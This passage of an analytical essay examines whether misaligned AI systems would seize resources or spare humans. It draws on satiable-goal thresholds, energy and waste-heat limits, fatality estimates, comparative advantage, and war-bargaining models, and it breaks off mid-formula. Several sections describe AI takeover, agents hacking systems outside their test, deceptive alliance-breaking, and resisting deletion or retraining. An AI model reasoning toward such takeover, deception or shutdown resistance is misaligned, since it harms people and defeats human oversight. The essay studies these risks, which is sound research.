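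Satiability also means that a weaker concern for humans can be enough to prevent a takeover. Suppose success is certain. The agent with the 91% threshold gains only 0.09 by taking everything, about a tenth of the value it already has. It leaves humans alone if its dislike of disempowering them outweighs that gain. The agent with proportional value gains 99 times what it already has, so a mild dislike of harming people wouldn't stop it.

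The thresholds also depend heavily on how much the agent would lose if it failed. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with 0.9% of all resources instead of nothing, the 91% threshold drops to about 9%. This matters because an AI system might expand in small steps, none of which puts its existing share at risk. An agent with a nearly satisfied goal has little reason to risk everything on one attempt, but it may still take more resources when doing so carries almost no risk.

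### How the appetite could return

Thorstad treats an agent's other goals as a restraint, as they are for the man who won't rob the bank. But a pessimist can argue from the same fact that a system with several goals might have one that can never be fully satisfied, and that once the system had satisfied the others, it would devote all remaining resources to that one.

Suppose 1% of resources fully satisfies all of an agent's goals except one, and the remaining goal has value proportional to resources and a weight w in the total. Keeping 1% is worth 1 − 0.99w and taking everything is worth 1, so the agent gambles when

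$$p>1-0.99\,w.$$

If the insatiable goal has no weight (w = 0), the agent never gambles, and it has no reason to take more even if success is certain. With a weight of 1%, it gambles once its chance of failure drops below about 1%. A small weight therefore gives the agent a reason to take more but leaves it very cautious. That caution is less reassuring in a superintelligence, which might be able to make its chance of failure very small, than in a system that can't be sure of winning.

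An agent with a modest goal can also want a lot of resources if it wants to be ever more certain of achieving that goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* lists, alongside a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Pressing a button takes almost no resources, but the agent could always build another backup or wall, or remove one more person who might interfere.

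The satiable formula covers this case too. Read x/(x + 0.001) as the probability that the button stays pressed when the agent uses a share x to guard it. With 1% of resources, the chance of losing the button is 9%, and with everything it is 0.1%, so the agent again attacks only if its chance of success is above 91%. In general, let a be the risk to its goal if it lives alongside humans, b the risk that remains after a successful takeover, and f the chance that the takeover fails. If failure means losing the goal, the agent attacks when

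$$(1-f)(1-b)>1-a,$$

which for small risks is roughly when f + b is less than a. If 1% of resources already cut the risk to one in a million, a takeover with a one in 100,000 chance of failing would make the button less safe. So the wish for certainty leads to a takeover only if the agent sees coexistence as the greater danger. That depends on how much of a threat humans are and whether the two sides can strike a bargain.

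Developers might try to avoid this problem by building a system that stops at "good enough". The economist Herbert Simon proposed such agents in 1956, which carry out any plan that passes a set threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the general approach promising but doubt that a threshold alone makes a system safe. A plan to build a powerful helper that maximises the goal, for example, would easily pass.

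### What trained systems do

There is little direct evidence about resource-seeking, and the clearest cases come from very simple systems. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible and deforested new environments.

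Both agents gathered more than their task required, without any prompt to do so, but probably not for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave. Nothing suggests that the first agent worked out that spare keys might be useful later. Training had apparently led it to value keys for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests. This could be the more worrying way for an AI to come to want a lot of resources, because an agent that values keys for their own sake would still want more after it had enough to open the chests.

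Thorstad doubts that such mistakes carry over to systems trained on vast amounts of human writing. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test shows that the model understands the instruction as a person would. But it is weak evidence of how the model would act, because a model can behave well in conversation and still misbehave as an agent, as Anthropic's cheating model did.

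Clark reports that POWERplay, a set of tools released in 2022, measures these incentives in small simulated grid worlds, including some with several agents. The measurements describe how useful it is to hold certain positions in a grid, but we can't tell from them whether a frontier model would seek such positions. Clark also treats it as an open question whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a loss.

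In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face was outside the test, so the episode fits the claim that capable agents will take things nobody offered them when those things help them reach a goal. But it is poor evidence that agents would want unlimited resources, because the test was about hacking and the agents seem to have been after information for one task. A better experiment would give agents an ordinary job that needs a small, known amount of computing power, make much more easily available, and record how much they take after they finish the job.

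## Is there enough for both, and what would sparing humans cost?

The pessimistic argument assumes that humans need some of the resources that AI systems would take. If there were plenty for everyone, even an AI system that wanted an enormous amount could leave people alone. Energy is a good resource to check first, because every machine needs it and physicists know well how much is available.

### The energy budget

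Satellites measure about 1,361 watts of sunlight on each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, 150 million kilometres. Over a whole sphere of that radius, this adds up to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's total output. Earth catches only the light that hits its disc, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. With r for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, both in metres, its share is

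$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

In 2019 humanity used about 609 exajoules of energy, an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of what the Sun emits.

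The Sun could power an AI economy that used trillions of times as much energy as today's and still leave humans all they need. But AI systems would have to start on Earth, with the mines, factories and power stations that humans have built. Whether they got in people's way would depend on how fast the AI economy grew before it could expand beyond Earth.

### Machines that build machines

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth in physical production, in which machines make more machines without human labour. Unlike an intelligence explosion, it needs no further gains in intelligence once AI systems can do human work.

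Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains how a shortage of human labour limits growth. More factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make robots to replace human workers, nearly all output could go into more factories and robots. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

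Binder calculates how fast such an economy could grow at most, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and figures for the equipment each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. The rates below assume that plants run around the clock except for maintenance and similar stops.

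| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus dearer mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

If plants never stopped, the last two doubling times would drop to 9 and 15 months. Binder includes no new technology beyond what automation requires, so he considers these rates conservative.

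All of this depends on full automation. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. He also expects growth to start slowly. Even if AI systems could do all human work tomorrow, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

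Today's robot industry is growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts its average doubling time at about three years. The supply of high-precision reducers currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times as many as manufacturers now make.

### How soon growth would crowd people out

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T. If machines add a fraction x to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the warming is

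$$\Delta T=T\left[(1+x)^{1/4}-1\right]\approx\frac{Tx}{4}.$$

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The table starts from 2019 energy use and assumes it keeps doubling. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would probably increase the warming.

| Doublings | Heat from machines, compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Time at 1% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
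|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.6 °C | 420 years | 6 years |
| 8 | 4% | 2.5 °C | 560 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 16% | 10 °C | 700 years | 10 years |
| 13 | 130% | 59 °C | 910 years | 13 years |

After thirteen doublings, machines would give off about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At one doubling every 26 months, the slowest rate in the previous table, this would take 28 years.

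The column for 1% growth is consistent with *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which found that an Earth-like planet whose energy use grew by about 1% a year could become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. An industrial explosion would shorten that to a few decades, though the oceans would delay some of the warming. If the machines burned coal, carbon dioxide would cause problems much sooner.

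Energy use might grow more slowly than output. Abbot and Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute about this, often between natural scientists, who think finite resources limit growth, and economists, who expect better productivity and substitutes to loosen that limit. The economists' answer seems less convincing for an economy of machines that build machines, because so much of that economy is construction, machinery and metals.

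Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground absorbs most of that sunlight anyway, but they would need land. If panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, which is generous, six doublings would require about a fifth of Earth's land, and eight would require more than four-fifths.

AI systems and humans could compete fiercely for resources on Earth within a decade or two of the start of an industrial explosion, even though the solar system has far more energy than either needs. AI systems could avoid this by moving heavy industry into space early, growing more slowly, or housing people in shelters, but each option would delay them.

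### The price of a delay

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that keeping people alive in shelters would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth as well, by doing more of the growth in space, would cause a longer delay. In the discussion under the report, he estimates that delay at less than three years and probably less than one.

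A year's delay would matter little to an AI system that plans to spread through other galaxies over billions of years. It would mainly lose the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carried out of reach during that year. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources the system could ever use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier guessed between a billionth and a trillionth in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023).

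These estimates assume that AI systems are extraordinarily patient. If an AI system discounted the future by only 1% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value it hoped to gain by about 0.08%, more than 800,000 times a loss of one billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience as an exception to his argument. He adds that impatient AI systems would care less about taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

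A race between AI systems would also make sparing humans a greater sacrifice. If two systems doubled their industry every year and one paused growth for a month to protect people, it would end up about 6% smaller than its rival, which might be enough to lose a war.

### Why a low price is not enough

In 2024, Yudkowsky disputed the inference some people make that superintelligent machines would leave humans alone because doing so would take so little of their resources. He imagined superintelligences surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. He compared this with the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, then about $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault wouldn't send a stranger that much just because he could easily afford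 it.

To predict whether Arnault will spend $77 on a biscuit, you need to know whether he wants it, and the size of his fortune is little help. Yudkowsky wasn't calling him mean, since Arnault might happily buy the biscuit if he wanted it. Likewise, a superintelligence with no interest in humans has no reason to accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

Soares makes a similar argument about life on Earth. Much like the agent in his model with Benson-Tilsen, an indifferent AI system could burn living things for energy as well as using the Sun. He recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true of the entire planet, burning all life on Earth would yield only as much energy as the Sun emits in half a millisecond, but a completely indifferent agent would still do it.

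This is a good answer to the view that abundance alone would keep humans safe. The comparison with Arnault is less fair in one respect, because humans already have the sunlight and are only asking to keep it. Many people who would never send $77 to a stranger wouldn't steal it from one either. But they hold back because they care about strangers or about stealing, so the dispute is about whether an AI system would care about anything of that kind.

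### Would slight care be enough?

Christiano thinks an AI might well care enough to spare humans. If doing so takes a billionth of its resources or less, even a very weak preference for or against human survival matters more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on all sorts of causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects the preferences of AI systems to form messily, as human preferences do, and sees many ways they could come to care a little about the civilization that made them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with nearly all of this. He objected to telling people that they will almost certainly die if that isn't true, since most people care more about their own families than about distant galaxies.

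Soares thinks that getting an AI system to care about humans even slightly, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good aims. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such a system to replace humans with an altered version that suits it better, much as people who preserved nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

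A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the basket with apples.

The difference between these two kinds of care matters more than the exact price. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI system gives up by sparing humans. One kind of agent sets aside a share w of whatever it has for human survival, so it spares people when

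$$w>c.$$

If c is a billionth, a w of one in a million is a thousand times more than it needs. The other kind compares each possible use of its resources and picks the best. If it can reach N galaxies and values human survival as much as k galaxies filled with whatever it likes most, it spares people when

$$k>cN.$$

If a billion galaxies are in reach and c is the same, the AI has to value human survival more than an entire galaxy to spare humans, which takes more than slight care.

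Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind, and that people often show it. He said that even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one extra galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a poor fit for an agent trained by trial and reward. Neither has direct evidence about how a superintelligence would care. An agent with satiable goals would gain almost nothing from an extra galaxy, so it would be easier to satisfy.

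Slight preferences could also do harm. The same commenter pointed out that an AI system might have a small wish to make Earth more beautiful, more law-abiding or free of cancer, and might kill everyone by acting on it. If sparing humans takes so few resources that an AI would do it out of a slight liking for them, a slight dislike could just as easily lead it to kill them.

### Could someone be watching?

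An AI system that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if it thought someone more powerful could be watching. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their future could run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and could reward those that behave kindly. An AI system that had just taken over couldn't be certain it wasn't in such a simulation. It might also expect to one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans.

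Let q be the probability that somebody will reward kindness, and g the size of the reward as a share of all the AI system's resources. Sparing humans pays if

$$qg>c.$$

For an AI system, a one-in-a-million chance of a reward equal to 1% of its resources is worth ten times as much as a billionth of those resources. But other tiny probabilities can cancel this expected gain. A commenter noted that some observers might reward the AI system more for keeping humans in frozen storage, or as curiosities, than for letting them live as they liked. The potential rewarders also have to exist, and the AI system has to take them seriously.

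Opinions about this motive differ. In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 75% chance that outside incentives would favour keeping humans alive, provided the AI responds to such incentives and nobody offers more for some other outcome. One reader of Redwood Research's post gave a 5% to 10% chance that dealings with aliens would save humans. Greenblatt had written in an earlier comment that "it seems totally insane to depend on this".

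### Three motives for harm

An AI system might kill people to use their resources, to remove a threat, or as a side effect of its own growth. Abundant resources reduce the first risk far more than the other two.

An AI system that can collect the Sun's whole output would gain almost nothing by taking people's bodies, food and sunlight. It would have to be completely indifferent to humans and extremely thorough to kill them for these resources. Christiano considers this possible but less likely than the other ways AI systems might kill humanity.

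People could threaten a superintelligence even if there were enough resources for both. Soares points out that if humanity has just built one superintelligence, it could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Shulman answers that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with what the humans themselves consume, and Christiano thinks that far less than a trillionth of an advanced civilization's resources would reduce the danger to almost nothing.

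Shulman and Christiano are convincing about an AI system that already controls everything, but their argument doesn't carry over to a weaker one still fighting for control. A weaker system might threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments back down, or find that it couldn't win without killing them.

Greenblatt finds human coups somewhat reassuring because they usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* replied that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, whereas an AI system with robots wouldn't need any. Greenblatt countered that rulers of mineral-rich countries don't need many subjects either. He also thinks an AI system might keep people alive because it needs human allies for a while.

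The abundant resources are in space, but growth would begin on Earth, where its side effects could still kill people. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. An AI system that cared very slightly about humans could prevent these deaths if it was patient and had no rivals, but it might not prevent other harms. Greenblatt notes that such a system might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. People who saw that coming would probably fight, which would make them a threat as well as an obstacle.

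### How many people would die in a takeover?

Greenblatt's estimates combine these considerations. By a takeover, he means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, and don't get it through deals with humans that they mostly honour. If that happens, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts it as death if an AI system changes someone into a very different person without their informed consent. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

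1. There is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else gives them a reason. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI systems are impatient, are racing one another or never get round to such a minor priority. Together these give about a 70% chance that slight motives protect people from industrial growth.
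2. The AI systems might care much more than slightly, which Greenblatt considers about 30% likely, or might not want rapid growth. After allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction.
3. AI systems that actively want to kill or remake people add about an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction.
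4. If industrial growth doesn't wipe humans out, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

He concludes that humans go extinct in about 25% of cases and that around 35% of people die in the rest. The expected share of deaths is

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51.$$

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and his estimates have changed a lot. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then cut this to about 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 post, he became more pessimistic about industrial growth, estimating a 35% chance that it kills most people and a 25% chance that it causes something close to extinction. If his other figures stay the same, the overall chance of extinction rises to about a third.

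The result depends most on Greenblatt's 85% in the first step. The reader who doubted that aliens would help thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would have even a slight reason to keep humans alive. Replacing Greenblatt's figure with that one gives a nearly 90% chance that industrial growth kills most of humanity.

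## Would trade and law protect humans, or would conflict pay?

An AI system that didn't care about humans might still leave them alone if they had something to sell it, or if attacking them was not worth the risk. People already live safely among millions of strangers who don't care about them, largely thanks to trade and law. These protections appeal to people who doubt that developers will manage to give AI systems good aims.

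### A worse worker can still find a buyer

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would, even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 designs or 100 meals, while a human can make 1 design or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but the human has a comparative advantage in meals, because the AI gives up one design for each meal it makes and the human gives up only a tenth of a design.

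If they trade at half a design per meal, the human can cook for an hour and sell her 10 meals for 5 designs, five times as many as she could have made in that time. The AI gives up 5 designs for the meals, but would have given up 10 by spending its time cooking them. Both gain at any exchange rate between a tenth of a design and one design per meal.

This calculation assumes that the human is alive and has somewhere to live. Suppose the land and energy that keep her alive would let machines make another 20 designs an hour. If she owns them, she can keep living there and selling meals, so trade still benefits her. If she rents them, her 5 designs an hour won't cover a rent of 20. A higher price for her meals wouldn't be enough, because the AI won't pay more than one design per meal, so she can't earn more than 10 an hour. If the AI could take the land and energy, it would gain 20 designs an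 hour and lose only the 5 it makes by trading with her.

Improving the AI doesn't raise her earnings above what the land would yield. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, it still gives up one design for each meal it makes, so she still can't earn more than 10 designs an hour, while the same land would now yield 200. If only its designing improves tenfold, the most she can earn rises to 100 designs an hour, which is still half of what the land would yield.

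The economist Anton Korinek points out in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek* that comparative advantage shows two parties can both gain from an exchange, but not that either can make a living from it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Robin Hanson, who is much more optimistic about AI, gives the example of horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep when cars replaced them.

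### Does scarce computing power keep wages up?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He argues that AI needs computing power, which is limited, so if chips can always do something more valuable than cooking, nobody will want to waste them on cooking, and people will get the work. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly describes people as limited by time and AI as limited by computing power. When Smith reposted his article two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

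How well this protects wages depends on the price of AI time. In the example, the AI needs six minutes to cook what the human cooks in an hour, so nobody will pay her more per hour than the price of six minutes of AI time. She can earn up to $50 an hour if AI time rents for $500 an hour, but only 50 cents if it rents for $5. Smith's argument therefore depends on AI time staying expensive even as AI systems become far more numerous.

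Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world with strong AI. For example, the textbook example assumes each side has a fixed number of workers. A country can't quickly double its population, but a company can run another copy of an AI system on every new chip. In an industrial explosion like Binder's, the supply of AI time would grow extremely fast.

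Smith can answer that demand might grow just as fast. If each new chip goes straight to valuable work, AI time stays expensive however cheap the chips are to make. The effect on people then depends on what limits the supply of computing. If the limit is a specialised machine that only chipmakers use, people can earn good wages without competing for it. If the limit is energy or land, the scarcity that keeps AI time expensive also makes food and heating expensive. Smith concedes that his argument has a problem if people have to outbid AI systems for such things. Binder found that energy would be the tightest bottleneck with current technology, so this exception could easily be the normal case.

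Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. They divide human work into small tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are enough extremely complex tasks, with no upper limit on complexity, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. This is their most hopeful scenario, but it fits slow automation better than an intelligence explosion, because a superintelligence would leave people few complex tasks.

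Some work might remain even then, perhaps because customers want a human to do it, but having work wouldn't guarantee a good living. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages.

### Losing out within the law

People who own land, shares or power stations could live on the income from them instead of wages. The danger is that AI systems might slowly outbid these owners.

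*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) treats machines as agents that use resources, as people do. Its "absorption frontier" shows every combination of human and machine populations that an economy could support indefinitely. Each extra machine leaves room for fewer humans if machines aren't very productive, but the two populations can help each other if machines are more productive. For example, if a piece of land can feed 100 people, and each machine uses up one person's food but produces enough for three, then with ten machines the land can support 120 people.

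The frontier only shows what is possible. If the machines controlled the extra output, they might use it to build more machines rather than feed the additional 20 people. Korinek says the outcome depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain control outside the market, or within it by being more productive or more patient. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes Korinek's fear that superintelligent entities could take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep most people poor, and in this modern version of his trap the growing population would be machines. Korinek has the same worry about artificially enhanced humans, so a human-led explosion wouldn't automatically avoid this danger.

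AI systems can gain a large share of wealth just by saving more than humans do. Suppose all capital earns 30% a year, close to the slowest growth rate in Binder's calculations. AI systems start with 1% of the capital and reinvest everything they earn, while humans start with the other 99% and spend half their earnings. After about 37 years, the AI systems own half of all wealth.

Humans are also about 190 times richer by then. Hanson relies on this kind of growth when he argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings now could support many surviving descendants if property rights are secure in the future. For most goods, he says, what matters is how much you have, not whether others have more. He makes an exception for things like seaside property, where rich neighbours can outbid you.

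However, farmland may be more like seaside property than like most goods, because machines can make more houses and robots but not more of Earth's surface. In the same example, if each side can afford a share of the land equal to its share of the wealth, and people need a tenth of the land to feed themselves, they can no longer afford that tenth after about 55 years. They could avoid this by owning the land outright and refusing to sell it, but anyone who started with nothing would still depend on wages or on the generosity of owners. All of this assumes that AI systems keep respecting property long after they could take what they want.

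### Shared law or shared values?

Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people worry too much about what machines will want. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most chose weak, short-lived ones that would be easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson argues that if you were forced to move to another country, you would want one where you could earn a living, buy things you like and not be robbed, and you probably wouldn't study surveys of its people's values.

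He thinks people should want AI systems to be good trading partners while the systems are roughly as capable as people. Once they are far more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. Humans would have little left to sell, but they could live comfortably on their savings if the AI systems kept to the law. He was most hopeful about a world in which AI systems kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, because robbing humans could then weaken rules that the AI systems also relied on.

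Chalmers had warned that a system with the wrong values would bring disaster. In his reply, Hanson said he didn't mean that there was nothing to fear or that values made no difference. He recommended that humans and machines live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that they share institutions that distinguish between them as little as possible.

Sharing institutions with AI systems would help, but many societies have carefully enforced contracts among citizens while enslaving or dispossessing other people. A legal system can benefit its members without protecting everyone. AI systems could agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans, much as people respect each other's but not that of bees.

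A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* objected that if engineers can make machines value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. Unless the machines value obeying the law, it's unclear why they would obey it. Hanson would have to answer that they would obey out of self-interest, as many people do. But people who break the law face police who are stronger than they are. Another commenter thought law could keep the peace only if it also prevented any one machine from gaining centralised power.

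Human governments might also lose interest in protecting their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago compares a society run on AI labour with a state that lives on oil. Such a state gets its money from oil rather than from taxing its people, so it has less reason to invest in them, and it tends to do worse than countries with more varied economies. If AI did all the valuable work, every government could be in that position, and governments might use the law against their citizens before any AI system had broken it.

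### From a conflict game to a trading game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes conflict more likely. AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or retrain them at will. An owner has good reason to do so if a system is even partly misaligned, because a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. The system then has good reason to resist, and because governments would probably side with the owner, it also has reason to see all of humanity as a threat.

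They argue that the result is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Each cell in the table below gives the value of the whole future to humans, then to the AI. The numbers are illustrative.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
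| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. They also reject a simple right not to be switched off, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more capable, and because the right would benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

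They propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Courts can enforce small deals, but not a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. In a small deal, humans might give an AI system some computing power to use as it likes in return for a cure for a cancer. After billions of such deals, each side would have much to lose by destroying the other.

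Suppose future trade is worth 5 to each side, provided that both stay peaceful.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now it's best to stay peaceful if the other side does. But if the other side attacks, it's still best to attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If a side thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability q, peace is the better choice when

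$$8q>5q+1(1-q),$$

or when q is above 25%. If trade were worth only 2.5, q would have to be above 67%.

Talking might not create that confidence. An AI system that planned to attack would also want humans to believe it was peaceful, because attacking peaceful humans is worth 5 to it and attacking armed ones only 1. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, an AI system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average person, in part by persuading people to form alliances that it then breaks. They think law could still help by giving humans and AI systems shared expectations about how each will behave.

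Their proposal is weakest when humans have little to offer. The AI attacks if attacking is worth more than 8, and its gains would include everything that humans own. The landowner who sold meals had the same problem, because she brought the AI 5 designs an hour, while her land would have brought it 20. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may remain useful long after machines surpass them, because people will still be better at a few things and have a comparative advantage in others. They limit their main argument to AI systems of "moderate power", which are strong enough to threaten humans but could still lose a conflict. A system that could reliably win one might not need anything from humans.

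The proposed rights also carry a risk. If AI systems could own property, they could begin to accumulate wealth, as in Korinek's scenario, and they would probably most want to buy computing power. Each sale would make peace more profitable but also make the AI stronger in any later fight.

### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

A fight between humans and AI systems would waste resources, so there should always be some division of resources that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason rational states still go to war is that no one can make them keep their promises.

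His simplest example has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve this, because repeated cooperation usually depends on punishing cheaters, and a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish anyone. Salib and Goldstein would have to answer that a gunslinger who kills the other also loses a good customer.

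Fearon shows that a large advantage to striking first can rule out every stable peace. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a prize worth 1 is 50% if it attacks first and 20% if humans do, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The AI will attack unless it gets at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the prize, and humans will attack unless they get at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. These shares add up to more than 1, so however the prize is divided, at least one side would rather attack. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare between states and that first-strike advantages usually just make other causes of war more dangerous. Such cases could be more common with AI, since a system that had secretly copied itself to thousands of machines might be much harder to stop than if its operators had acted first.

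He gives more weight to preventive war, which a declining power starts because its rival is growing. This fits an intelligence explosion well. In a simple example with two periods, each period has a prize worth 1. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes that period's prize and any later one. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.95 in the second.

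If humans fight now, they have a 70% chance of both prizes, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the most they can get now is the whole first prize. But in the second period the AI could fight for an expected 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so it won't accept less. That leaves humans at most 0.15 of the second prize, so peace is worth at most 1.15 to them.

| | Humans | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
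| Fight now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace without binding promises | at most 1.15 | at least 0.85 | 2.0 |
| A deal both prefer to fighting | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The deal in the last row would give humans all of the first prize and 40% of the second. The AI has good reason to offer it now. But once the AI is stronger, it can get 0.85 by fighting, so it has no reason to settle for the 0.6 that the deal would give it. Humans can foresee this, so they don't trust the AI to keep the deal, even if they know it is sincere today.

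Peace would probably be worth less than 1.15 to humans. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Fighting in the second period would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to humans, so the AI could demand the whole second prize and leave them with 1.0 in total.

More generally, let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later and c the cost of a fight to each side. Even on the best possible terms, humans do better by fighting now if

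$$2(1-p_1)-c>1+(1-p_2+c),$$

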